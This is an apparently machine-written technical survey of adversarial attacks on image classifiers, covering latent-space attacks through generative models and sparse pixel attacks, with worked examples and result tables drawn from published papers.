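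A decoder whose code is too long can make this worse. Suppose the data lie in the plane of the first two axes, but the decoder has a superfluous third code number that moves the output by only 0.001 along the third axis. The columns of J are then (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.001). They span the whole space, so the projection J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg removes nothing and returns the full gradient (0.3, 0.4, 1.2). The unnormalised version JJᵀg shrinks the third component to about 0.000001, because it weights each direction by the square of the decoder's response. The attacker can keep the orthogonal projection and discard directions in which the decoder barely responds, but choosing the cutoff again means choosing k.

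## Searching inside a generative model

An attacker who has a decoder can stay on the learned surface without computing tangent vectors. They encode the input, change its code and decode the result. Every decoder output lies on this surface, so the attacker never has to leave it and return.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) states this latent-space attack as an optimisation problem. Let x be the input, y its true label, f the classifier and L the loss. The attacker computes the code z = enc(x) and solves

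maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) over ζ, subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η,

where ζ is the change to the code and η limits the change to each code number. PGD can solve this with few alterations, and *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) uses it in this way.

The attacker decodes z + ζ, computes the loss and backpropagates the gradient through the classifier and the decoder. If g is the gradient with respect to the decoded input, the gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀg, where J is the decoder's Jacobian at the current code. The sign step and the reset to the limit then apply to the code's entries instead of the pixels. Taking signs doesn't move the decoded input off the surface, because every code decodes to a point on it.

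The attack also follows the surface where it curves. Suppose the decoder maps an angle z to the point (10 cos z, 10 sin z), so its surface is the circle of radius 10 that a tangent step of length 1 missed by about 0.05. Changing z by 0.1 radians moves the point a distance of 1 along the circle. The point stays exactly on the circle, as it would even if z changed by half a turn.

If the surface is flat, this advantage disappears. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) works through the case of a linear decoder, dec(z) = Wz + μ. Leaving out noise, the best code for x is (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(x − μ), and the attack returns

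μ + W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(x − μ) + Wζ.

The last term is an ordinary tangent step. The rest is the projection of x onto the surface, so the attack replaces x with the nearest point on the surface before taking that step.

### A small change of code

The limit η applies to the code, but people and classifiers receive the decoded input. For a small ζ, the input changes by about Jζ, whose length depends on the direction of ζ. If the columns of J are (5, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0), raising the first code number by 0.1 moves the input by 0.5, and raising the second by 0.1 moves it by 0.01. The same limit on the code therefore allows input changes that differ fifty-fold in size.

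An attacker can search for the sensitive directions without any classifier. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) searches within a Euclidean distance ε of the original code for the code whose output differs most from the original output. To first order, the best change is along the direction that J stretches most, and it moves the output by ε times the largest singular value of J (5 in the example). If the limit applies to each code number separately, a longer code allows a larger total change. A limit of 0.1 on each of 100 code numbers allows a change of Euclidean length 1 (0.1 × √100), which a decoder with the same largest singular value could turn into a change of up to 5 in the output.

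A bound on the code therefore does not guarantee that the true label stays the same. In a generator trained on all ten digits, a small change to the code may turn a 3 into an 8, making "8" the correct answer. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training* treats bounded latent changes as visually indistinguishable from the original, but this depends on the decoder and the size of η. To address this problem, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* trains a separate generator for each class. A generator trained only on 3s should decode nearby codes as 3s, but the attacker then needs enough labelled data to train a generator for every class.

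*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) examined the problem on synthetic images that a model had to classify as intersecting or non-intersecting. The image generator was fully differentiable, so the attack could run directly on the generator's inputs. As the permitted change grew, more of the true labels changed, and the attack had only limited success.

### Autoencoders and GANs

An autoencoder has both an encoder and a decoder, so it fits the formula directly. Most attackers use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns codes that follow a simple known distribution, so that codes near those of real inputs also decode to plausible outputs. An attacker without the classifier's gradient can search at random. *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (2020) changes one number in the code at a time, tries random values within a range, and keeps the smallest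 change that fools the classifier.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell generated data from real data. GANs tend to produce sharper images than VAEs, but a standard GAN has no encoder, so the attacker has to use optimisation to find the code whose output best matches the input. This search, called GAN inversion, is slow and often imperfect.

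An early defence, DefenseGAN, also uses a GAN. It replaces each input with a close match from the generator before classifying it, which should remove any off-manifold perturbation. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) reports breaking it with a latent-space attack, which searches for a code whose output is close to the original image but is classified differently. The generator can already produce this image, so the defence has little to remove. Because the defence may recover a slightly different code, the attack adds random noise to the code during the search and looks for one that works on average over that noise.

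### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a network F with an exact inverse. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) encodes a CIFAR-10 image as z = F(x), searches for the worst bounded change to z with the same steps as PGD, and decodes the result with F⁻¹. Decoding an unchanged z returns the original image, so a flow has no reconstruction error.

A drawback of standard flows is that the code must have as many numbers as the input has coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has a code of 3,072 numbers, and every possible image, including static, has its own code. The columns of the decoder's Jacobian span the entire input space, so only the bound on the code and the likelihood the flow assigns to each code keep the result natural. The paper still describes its attack as a search over on-manifold examples, because the flow models the data. It uses the perturbations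 mainly to train better classifiers. AdvFlow, an earlier attack on black-box models, also searches the latent space of a flow, but it then forces the image back within an ordinary limit on pixel changes, which removes any guarantee from the flow.

### Steering a diffusion model

The many denoising steps of a diffusion model give an attacker many places to intervene. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, start from random noise and instruct the model to generate an image of the true class y. After each denoising step they push the unfinished image x̄ₜ₋₁ towards a wrong label y′:

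x̃ₜ₋₁ = x̄ₜ₋₁ + σₜ² · s · ∇ log p(y′ | x̄ₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the target classifier assigns, σₜ is the noise level of the step and s, set to 0.3, is the strength of the push. The next denoising step removes some of what looks unnatural, and the next push adds more evidence for y′. At the end of the 1,000 steps, Huang and Tang adjust the starting noise in the direction that favours y′ and generate again, three times in all. They can also copy in the parts of a reference photograph that matter most to the classifier.

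This goes beyond the encode, change and decode scheme, because the image doesn't have to start as a particular input. The image is adversarial only if it shows the class the attacker asked for. Huang and Tang assessed their images with automatic quality measures, which don't show how a person would label them.

They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet classes, with ten target models. The table gives success rates in per cent for attacks computed on each of four models. "Transfer" is the average success rate on the other nine models.

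| Model used for the attack | PGD, same model | ScoreAdv, same model | PGD, transfer | ScoreAdv, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 23.8 | 51.2 |
| VGG19 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 20.8 | 50.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 94.2 | 93.4 | 18.9 | 49.8 |
| ViT-B | 86.4 | 88.7 | 25.0 | 57.3 |

ScoreAdv gains little over PGD on the model used to craft the attack, but when the images are transferred to other models, its success rate is roughly double PGD's or higher. It also better survives purification, a defence that adds noise to an input and removes it with a diffusion model. On Inception-v3, purification cut PGD's success by 51.2 percentage points and ScoreAdv's by 18.7. The smaller drop is consistent with ScoreAdv's images being more natural according to the diffusion model, but a purifier and an attack that both rely on diffusion models may also share the same errors.

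ScoreAdv needs the gradient of some classifier, but *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses only the confidence scores of the model under attack. The attack starts from a real image and compresses it with the encoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. It then runs the last five of the generator's 20 denoising steps in reverse to get a noisy code, and denoises that code again. Before the first step and after each of the five, it tries random changes to the unfinished code and measures how much each raises the score of the strongest wrong class. The average of these changes, weighted by their effects, estimates the gradient, and the attack moves every number in the code by a small step along it.

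With up to 120 queries at each of the six points, or 720 per image, the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet models fell from 89.4 to 12.1 per cent, an attack success rate of about 86 per cent. Accuracy was 21.3 per cent with 360 queries and 17.7 per cent under the best transfer-based attack. At 720 queries, accuracy ranged from 4.5 per cent for a large MLP-Mixer to 22.4 per cent for ConvNeXt and Swin-B. On four adversarially trained models, accuracy fell from 83.2 to 9.6 per cent.

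Chen and colleagues also tried using all the queries to alter the starting code, then letting the model denoise it without further changes, which is closer to the original formula. With 360 queries, this left ResNet-50 with 34.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 21.8 per cent when they spread the queries over the denoising steps. Changing one number in the code at a time was much less effective, leaving an average accuracy of 70.8 per cent even with 720 queries.

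However, spreading the attack over the steps loosens the bound. Each adjustment can change a number in the code by at most 0.1, but six adjustments can add up, and nothing limits the change in the final pixels. The strongest version also steers the denoising towards the runner-up class. This lowered accuracy to 6.1 per cent, but Chen and colleagues caution that it can introduce features of the competing class, so some of the additional misclassifications may be less clearly wrong.

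### Too little room and an imperfect copy

Critics of latent-space attacks raise two objections. A code of k numbers gives the attacker only k directions to search, out of the n coordinates of the input, and few of the nearby errors may lie on such a thin surface. Encoding and decoding also alter the input before the attack has begun. The total perturbation has two parts:

dec(z + ζ) − x = [dec(z + ζ) − dec(z)] + [dec(z) − x].

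The attacker chooses the first part. The second is the reconstruction error, which remains even when ζ is zero.

The two problems make each other worse when the perturbation must be small. Suppose the finished example must lie within distance 1 of the original, the surface is flat nearby, and the closest point on it is 0.8 away. By Pythagoras, the attacker can then move only √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 along the surface from that point. If the closest point is more than 1 away, no example on the surface qualifies, so the attack fails against any classifier. An attacker who takes tangent steps from the original input can move the full distance of 1.

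The loss in reconstruction can be large. Chen and colleagues compared their finished images with the originals using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The main versions of the attack averaged between 0.61 and 0.72. The version that changed one code number at a time had the highest similarity, but it reached only 0.72 even at 360 queries, where the models were still 79.6 per cent accurate. Since this attack had so little effect on accuracy, it probably changed little in the images, which suggests that much of the loss came from encoding and decoding.

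Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar pattern with Latent-HSJA, which searches the latent space of a GAN using only the labels that the target model returns. On a face identification task, its images had a similarity to the originals of 0.72 after 1,000 queries and 0.81 after 10,000. The corresponding figures for HSJA, which searches among pixels, were 0.57 and 0.82. The latent search levelled off, as would be expected if reconstruction error limited how similar its images could be to the originals.

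A defender could also detect the attack by flagging inputs that an autoencoder reconstructs too well. A natural image usually loses some detail in an autoencoder, but an image that the same autoencoder produced may lose almost none when it passes through again.

### Latent chords

Khine and colleagues keep the part of the perturbation that the attacker chose and drop the rest. Instead of submitting the decoded image, they submit

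x + dec(z + ζ) − dec(z),

clipped to the valid range of pixel values. The difference between the two decoded images is a chord, a straight line between two points on the learned surface, and the attack adds this chord to the original. If ζ is zero, the result is the original image, with all its fine detail.

The attack needs only the model's output label. It first moves the code in some direction until the label changes, then locates the boundary by binary search. It tries small random changes around that boundary code and averages them, after flipping the sign of those that leave the label right. This average estimates the direction in which errors lie. The attack next searches along a semicircle from the original code to the boundary code. Every point on the semicircle is at least as close to the original code as the boundary code is, so a new boundary point found there gives an equal or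 smaller change. The attack repeats this process until it runs out of queries.

Khine and colleagues argue that chords also answer the objection that there is too little room to search. They prove that the set of all chords of a k-dimensional surface has at most 2k dimensions, and conclude that their method can search up to 2k dimensions instead of k. On a circle, where k is 1, the chords point in every direction and have every length up to the diameter, so together they fill a two-dimensional disc. But 2k is only an upper limit. For a straight line, k is also 1, but the chords all point along the line, so the set of chords has only one dimension.

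More importantly, the full set of chords requires both ends to move, but an attack on a single image fixes one end at dec(z) and moves only the other. The attacker can then reach only a copy of the learned surface, shifted to pass through the original image. This copy has at most k dimensions, so the chord method does not double the number of dimensions available for attacking a given image, although it does remove the reconstruction error. Khine and colleagues' comparison without the chord step fits this reading, since the images that came straight from the decoder were blurred and discoloured.

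They attacked 200 images, or 200 pairs for targeted attacks, on each of several classifiers, using an autoencoder trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average l2 length of the ImageNet perturbations after 10,000 queries, where smaller is better. HSJA and CGBA both search in pixel space, and CGBA uses the same semicircular search.

| Classifier | Goal | HSJA | CGBA | Latent chords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
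| ResNet-50 | any wrong label | 4.66 | 9.45 | 2.38 |
| ResNet-50 | chosen wrong label | 21.63 | 77.88 | 12.85 |
| VGG16 | any wrong label | 2.55 | 3.57 | 3.08 |
| VGG16 | chosen wrong label | 17.30 | 81.26 | 10.00 |
| ViT | any wrong label | 4.61 | 1.71 | 3.10 |
| ViT | chosen wrong label | 10.72 | 13.71 | 6.34 |

Khine and colleagues' headline claim, that their perturbations are six times smaller than those of earlier methods, comes from the comparison with CGBA in the targeted attack on ResNet-50. The factor is 1.7 against HSJA, and a pixel attack found smaller untargeted perturbations than theirs on ViT and VGG16. Their method did better on similarity. In targeted attacks that had to keep an SSIM of at least 0.75, it succeeded on nearly all images, while HSJA and CGBA failed entirely. On the face identification task, its similarity reached 0.9999, compared with 0.81 for Latent-HSJA.

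Adding the reconstruction error back to the decoder's output can move the result off the learned manifold. Suppose the real data lie on a circle of radius 10.5, and the decoder has learned a circle of radius 10. The original image (10.5, 0) decodes to (10, 0), leaving an error of (0.5, 0). If the attacker changes the code by a quarter turn, the decoder gives (0, 10), and adding back the error gives (0.5, 10). This point is 10.01 from the centre, almost half a unit inside the circle of real data, because the error came from a different place on the circle. With a change of 0.1 radians, the gap is about 0.002.

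For small changes, then, the chord method behaves much like a tangent step from the original image. Before clipping, the result's distance from the learned surface is at most the size of the original image's reconstruction error, so a detector that measures this distance may score the two images similarly. Khine and colleagues did not test this. They measured stealth by similarity to the original, and their face experiments used the autoencoder trained on ImageNet, whose surface does not model faces specifically.

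## Changing only a few coordinates

A sparse attack changes a few coordinates of the input and leaves the rest exactly as they were, whereas a latent-space or tangent-space attack can change nearly all of them. Some attackers can only change a few. A loan applicant can misstate their income but can't edit the repayment history the bank already holds, and a sticker on a road sign changes only the pixels it covers. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, compare sparse perturbations to dirt on a windscreen and regard l-infinity perturbations, which adjust every pixel slightly, as unrealistic in practice. Song, Go and colleagues (2026), in *SegPAR*, give dead pixels in a camera sensor as another example. Because dirt and dead pixels occur naturally, a model that errs when ten pixels change may err even without an attacker.

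### Why the search is hard

The attacker looks for the perturbation δ with the smallest l0 norm that makes the classifier err on x + δ, while keeping every coordinate of x + δ in its valid range. Alternatively, the attacker fixes a budget k and looks for any such δ with ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k that causes an error.

The l0 norm has no useful gradient for choosing which changes to undo, and the number of possible choices is enormous. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to pick ten of them. With a linear classifier the choice would be easy, because each pixel contributes separately to the score and the attacker could pick the ten with the largest contributions. In a deep network, two pixels may have no effect separately and still flip the label together. Song and colleagues describe identifying influential pixels as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case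 efficiently. Practical attacks find small sets of pixels but don't guarantee that these are the smallest possible.

### Adding and removing pixels

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from 2016, builds up a set of coordinates to change. It computes how each class's score responds to each coordinate, and gives a high saliency to coordinates that raise the score of a chosen wrong class, the target, while lowering the total score of the other classes. If raising a pixel changes the target's score at a rate of 0.5 and the other classes' total at a rate of −0.4, the pixel's saliency is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A pixel with rates of 0.9 and +0.1 has a saliency of zero, because raising it also raises the other classes' total. JSMA pushes the most salient coordinates towards an extreme value, recomputes the saliencies and repeats until the label changes.

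Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack starts by changing many pixels, then undoes the changes that contribute least. It runs an l2 attack, which may alter the whole image, and estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by the gradient at the adversarial image. It restores the pixel with the smallest contribution to the original value, keeps it fixed, and reruns the l2 attack on the rest. When the l2 attack no longer succeeds, the attacker uses the last set of pixels that worked.

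An early mistake can worsen the result of either procedure, since JSMA may add a pixel that later proves unnecessary, and Carlini and Wagner's attack can't bring back a pixel it has removed. Croce and Hein's CornerSearch avoids such sequences of choices and needs only the model's class scores. It first tries every one-pixel change that sets each of the three colour values to 0 or 1. This gives eight variants per pixel, or 8,192 for a CIFAR-10 image.

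If no single change flips the label, CornerSearch ranks the changes by how much they raise a rival class's score relative to the true class's, and keeps the best N = 100. It then tries random combinations of k changes, starting with k = 2 and increasing k after 1,000 combinations for each class have failed. The probability of drawing the change ranked i is (2N − 2i + 1)/N², so the top change is 199 times as likely to be drawn as the hundredth.

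Croce and Hein compared the attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. JSMA changed a median of 47 pixels, Carlini and Wagner's attack 11, and CornerSearch 2. The first two always succeeded, and CornerSearch succeeded on 99.6 per cent of images. On ImageNet images of 50,176 pixels, CornerSearch changed a median of 50 pixels and succeeded 93 per cent of the time. SparseFool, which minimises the l1 norm as a substitute for l0, always succeeded but changed a median of 101 pixels. CornerSearch took about 55 times as long as SparseFool, because it has to test more variants on larger images.

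### Keeping the k largest changes

PGD produces sparse perturbations if its projection step enforces a limit of k changed pixels. In this version, which Croce and Hein call PGD₀, each iteration takes a gradient step from the current image to a point y. It then finds the valid image closest to y that differs from the original image x in at most k pixels.

1. Clip every pixel of y to the valid range, and call the result z.
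2. Compute each pixel's gain, (y − x)² − (y − z)². This is the reduction in squared distance to y when the pixel takes its clipped value instead of its original one. In a colour image, add up the gains of the three colour values.
3. Keep the clipped values of the k pixels with the largest gains, and reset all other pixels to their original values.

Here is the projection for a grey image of four pixels with k = 2.

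| Pixel | Original x | After gradient step y | Clipped z | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0900 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.0625 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.0375 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.0025 | 0.40 |

The gradient step moves pixel 3 the furthest, by 0.40. But this pixel is already nearly white and can rise by only 0.05, so its gain is small and the projection resets it.

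PGD₀ is fast but can get stuck. Suppose every gradient step raises pixel 4 by 0.05 and leaves pixel 2 unchanged. After six steps pixel 4 would have changed more than pixel 2, but the projection resets pixel 4 to 0.40 after each step, so the increases never add up. With 100 pixels allowed on the ImageNet images, PGD₀ succeeded 39.3 per cent of the time, compared with 49.4 per cent for SparseFool and 64.0 per cent for CornerSearch.

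A later attack, Sparse-PGD, separates the size of the changes from their location. Song and colleagues describe the perturbation as the product of a tensor of magnitudes, with an entry for every pixel, and a mask that selects the locations. The attack optimises a continuous variable in place of the mask, and a top-k projection selects k pixels from it. The attack can update the magnitudes with a gradient that ignores the mask. Pixel 4 could then build up a large magnitude while the mask still excludes it, and take full effect once the mask includes it.

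### A smooth substitute for the count

Another approach replaces the l0 norm with a function that has a useful gradient. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use

S(δ) = Σ (1 − exp(−δᵢ² / 2σ²)),

where σ sets how large a change must be before it counts. A change much larger than σ adds nearly 1 to the sum, and a change much smaller than σ adds almost nothing.

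The perturbations v = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) and w = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) have the same l2 length. At σ = 1 their values of S are nearly equal, 0.121 and 0.123. At σ = 0.1 the values are 1.99 and 3.82, close to the true numbers of nonzero coordinates, 2 and 4.

The gradient of S with respect to δᵢ is (δᵢ/σ²) exp(−δᵢ²/2σ²). At σ = 0.1, it is 4.4 when δᵢ = 0.05 but 0.013 when δᵢ = 0.4. Minimising S therefore shrinks small changes towards zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged, which concentrates the perturbation on a few coordinates.

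Heshmati and colleagues' attack, ATOS, minimises a weighted sum of the classification loss and S. It starts with a σ large enough to make S convex, so that S by itself has no false minima. The sparse attack then halves σ at each of ten stages, with 200 gradient steps per stage, and rounds the image to the 256 standard brightness levels, which turns tiny changes into exact zeros. If the label has not changed, the attack starts again with more weight on the classification loss. To count pixels instead of colour values, Heshmati and colleagues add the squares of a pixel's three colour changes inside a single exponential.

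### How many pixels an attack needs

Heshmati and colleagues compared ATOS with PGD₀ and with GSA, an attack that starts from a dense perturbation and gradually makes it sparser. The table gives the average number of changed pixels. The least likely label is the one to which the model gives the lowest confidence, which makes it the hardest target.

| Model and data set | Goal | PGD₀ | GSA | ATOS |
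|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | any wrong label | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | least likely label | 22 | 38 | 16 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | any wrong label | 393 | 503 | 98 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | least likely label | 2,496 | 1,338 | 396 |
| ViT-S/16, ImageNet | any wrong label | 170 | 142 | 211 |
| ViT-S/16, ImageNet | least likely label | 2,966 | 520 | 501 |

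Heshmati and colleagues loosened each attack's settings until it succeeded, so the success rates, all 99.9 or 100 per cent, are less useful for comparing the attacks than the pixel counts. Both other attacks changed fewer pixels than ATOS on ViT-S/16 when any wrong label counted as success, so the counts don't support the claim that ATOS nearly always changes the fewest. The comparison also omits CornerSearch, which in 2019 needed an average of 2.75 pixels on a different CIFAR-10 network.

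An attacker who wants to change many labels at once has to change more pixels. Song and colleagues attacked segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene as, for example, road, car or pedestrian. Their attack uses only the labels the model returns and takes about 1,000 queries. On DeepLabv3, changing 3.3 per cent of the pixels reduced the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 0.80 to 0.10. On SegFormer, a transformer model, changing 4.0 per cent reduced it from 0.80 to 0.34.

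### As many coordinates as classes

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, argue that an attack on a network with m classes should need to change only about m coordinates, regardless of the network's depth or the input's size. Their argument covers targeted attacks and implies that the attacker can control every class score.

It applies to networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave other numbers unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region the class scores are a linear function of the input. Let x be the original image and y any image that the network assigns to the target class.

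1. Move in a straight line from x to y and record the class scores on the way. They trace a path of straight segments from the scores of x to those of y.
2. Return to x, choose m coordinates and hold all others fixed. In the current region, an m-by-m matrix M converts changes in these coordinates into changes in the scores.
3. Use the inverse of M to find the coordinate changes that make the scores follow the recorded path.
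4. At each region boundary or bend in the path, recompute M. Continue until the scores equal those of y.

The attack may take thousands of steps, but all of them alter the same m coordinates, so the l0 norm never exceeds m. This doesn't bound the l2 norm, because many short steps can add up to a long distance.

Crossing a boundary can change M so that the next step leads straight back, and the attack gets stuck. Shamir and colleagues predict m + 1 coordinates because the additional coordinate gives the attacker a choice of directions and so a way to avoid getting stuck. They tested this on a small MNIST network with ten classes. By changing the same 11 pixels in different ways, they made the network label a 7 as any other digit. They found no such examples with 10 pixels.

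A simpler model shows why high-dimensional inputs are easier to attack. Twenty flat boundaries can cut the input space into 2²⁰ cells, or about a million, one for each combination of sides. To reach a given cell, the attacker needs a direction that moves the input to the correct side of all twenty boundaries. Changing any two coordinates gives directions for 40 of these combinations. An input with 250 coordinates has 31,125 pairs, enough for 1.2 million combinations if none overlapped. In the experiments of Shamir and colleagues, the pairs covered about 35 per cent of the combinations at 250 coordinates, and coverage rose quickly as the number of coordinates increased.

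The theory makes the strong assumptions that the attacker knows the whole network and can compute with unlimited precision, and that every matrix M has an inverse. Shamir and colleagues also do not prove that the attack always reaches the target scores, since its steps could keep shrinking so that it never gets there.

For images, the most important assumption is that coordinates can take any value. Suppose there are two classes, A and B. Raising the first pixel by 1 adds 2 to A's score and 1 to B's, and raising the second by 1 adds 1 to A's and 3 to B's. To lower A's score by 1 and raise B's by 2, the attacker lowers the first pixel by 1 and raises the second by 1. Now suppose the two pixels change the scores in nearly the same proportion, so that raising the first by 1 adds 2 to both scores and raising the second by 1 adds 1 to A's and 1.1 to B's. To get the same result, the attacker has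 to lower the first pixel by 15.5 and raise the second by 30, but pixel values run only from 0 to 1.

Shamir and colleagues leave open how many more coordinates an attacker needs when pixel values have limits. Heshmati and colleagues tested a version of ATOS that counts individual colour values. To reach the least likely label, it had to change 35 values on CIFAR-10 and 691 on ResNet-152. The theory predicts 11 for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 1,001 for ImageNet's thousand. These numbers are of a similar order but don't test the theory closely. A real attack only has to make the target's score the highest, which should take fewer coordinates than matching every score, while the limits on pixel values should require more.

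The theory also implies that adversarial training cannot remove sparse adversarial examples, because the trained network is still piecewise linear and has the same number of classes. Croce and Hein found that training can still help when pixel values have to stay in range. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD₀ examples and attacked it with CornerSearch, allowing ten changed pixels. It kept 46.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 2.2 per cent for an ordinary network. Ten pixels contain 30 colour values, well above the predicted 11, so the limits on pixel values probably account for much of this resistance, unless the search missed some adversarial examples.

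### A few large changes or many small ones

The l0 norm does not limit the size of each change, so sparse attacks tend to push pixels to extreme values, and CornerSearch tries only such values. Croce and Hein show a photograph in which the attack altered only 0.04 per cent of the pixels, but the altered pixels clearly stand out from their surroundings. Isolated bright dots are rare in natural images, so such a perturbation probably leaves the data manifold.

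One remedy is to limit each change to a fixed size, but the right limit varies across the image because a change that is invisible in grass can be obvious in a clear sky. Croce and Hein therefore set a separate limit for each pixel. For each colour value, they compute the standard deviation across the pixel and its left and right neighbours, and again across the pixel and its upper and lower neighbours. They call the square root of the smaller one σ and let the attack multiply the colour value by any factor between 1 − κσ and 1 + κσ.

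Suppose a colour value is 0.5, with horizontal neighbours of 0.4 and 0.6 and vertical neighbours of 0.3 and 0.7. The standard deviations are about 0.08 and 0.16, so σ is about 0.28. With κ = 0.4, the setting for CIFAR-10, the attack can change the value by about 11 per cent. If the vertical neighbours were both 0.5, as they would be along a sharp vertical edge, σ would be zero and the attack could not change the value. Croce and Hein wanted to exclude such pixels because people easily notice a break in a straight edge.

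They inspected their example images by eye and found the changes imperceptible, but the limits made the attack much weaker. CornerSearch reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 2.2 per cent when it could change ten pixels without the local limits. Under those limits, it could change 100 pixels but reduced accuracy only to 52.4 per cent, and the corresponding version of PGD reduced it to 27.6 per cent.

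In *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021) allow each colour value to change by at most 0.05 and search for a perturbation that changes as few values as possible. They minimise the classification loss plus λ‖δ‖₀, where λ is the penalty for each changed coordinate. A homotopy algorithm solves a series of such problems, starting each from the solution to the previous one.

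1. Set λ so high that changing any coordinate costs more than it gains, then lower it until the first changes appear. Multiply this value by a constant to get the initial price.
2. Take a gradient step of size 1/L and compute each coordinate's gain, as in PGD₀. Keep the coordinates whose gain exceeds 2λ/L and reset the others.
3. Repeat step 2, limiting how many coordinates can join the perturbation in each round.
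4. If the average change is still well below 0.05, optimise the coordinates already in use before adding more.
5. If the attack has not succeeded, lower λ and continue from the current perturbation.

In the four-pixel example, a threshold of 0.05 would keep pixels 1 and 2, and lowering it to 0.03 would also keep pixel 3. The attacker therefore doesn't have to choose k in advance. Without the safeguards in steps 3 and 4, targeted attacks on ImageNet changed an average of 16,343 colour values instead of 2,889.

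The homotopy attack's perturbations can be sparser than another attack's and still have a larger l2 norm. In the main targeted test on ImageNet images, Zhu and colleagues changed an average of 2,706 of 268,203 colour values, while an earlier attack, SAPF, changed 54,743, about twenty times as many. Both attacks always succeeded, and their perturbations had similar l1 norms, 112 and 117. But the l2 norm was 2.13 for the homotopy attack and 0.98 for SAPF, because the homotopy attack changed most of its coordinates by nearly the full 0.05.

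ATOS can also limit the size of its changes by adding a smooth approximation of the l-infinity norm to the objective. In attacks that accept any wrong label, this raised the average number of changed pixels from 6 to 48 on the CIFAR-10 network, from 98 to 739 on ResNet-152 and from 211 to 459 on ViT-S/16. The largest change then averaged about 8 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and about 5 on the ImageNet models.

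### Grouping the changes

Counting changed pixels does not distinguish a compact patch from scattered dots of the same total size. Group sparsity instead counts the blocks of pixels that contain a change. Heshmati and colleagues slide a window across the image and treat all colour values inside it as one unit of S. Neighbouring windows overlap, so changing a pixel next to an existing change adds fewer new windows to the count than changing one elsewhere. As a result, the changes gather into patches.

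On ResNet-152, this version changed 666 pixels, while the version that counts pixels changed 98. However, the 666 pixels touched only 998 of the 8-by-8 windows that Heshmati and colleagues measured with. Each isolated pixel can touch 64 windows, so 98 scattered pixels could touch as many as 6,272. Another group attack, GSE, changed only 558 pixels but touched 1,392 windows, and it succeeded 98.4 per cent of the time, while this version always succeeded.

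Patches model stickers and dirt better than scattered pixels do. They also show which parts of the image the classifier relies on, but they don't make the perturbation less visible. On two adversarially trained ImageNet models, none of the group attacks produced invisible changes. Heshmati and colleagues present the perturbations from their own group attack as explanations of the model, because the altered patches often resemble features of the new class.

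### What an attack loses when it spreads out

Sparse perturbations concentrate the change on a few coordinates. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether attacks need this concentration to succeed. They fixed the l1 norm, which is the total amount of change, and capped the change to each colour value. For CIFAR-10, the total was 4. An attacker could reach that total without a cap by changing four colour values from 0 to 1, but would have to change at least 64 values under a cap of 16/255.

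Shirian and colleagues ran three existing l1 attacks with seven caps on the largest single change and looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95 per cent of the uncapped success rate. This cap was 32/255 or lower in all 18 combinations of attack and ordinarily trained model. The median combination kept 97 per cent of its success rate, while the largest single change fell by 80 per cent.

They also measured how widely each attack spread its perturbation, using the ratio ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂². This ratio equals the number of changed coordinates when all changes have the same size, and is lower when a few changes are much larger than the rest. It is 4 for the perturbation w above and 1.96 for v. Under the selected caps, the ratio nearly tripled in the median combination.

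The table shows results for one of the attacks, APGD-l1, a form of PGD with an l1 limit. Success rates are in per cent.

| Model and data set | Training | Tightest cap | Success without cap | Success with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 16/255 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 2/255 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ordinary | 4/255 | 89.0 | 85.0 |
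| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ordinary | 4/255 | 63.5 | 67.3 |
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | against l1 attacks | 32/255 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| XCiT-S12, ImageNet | against l-infinity attacks | no cap met the criterion | 20.8 | – |

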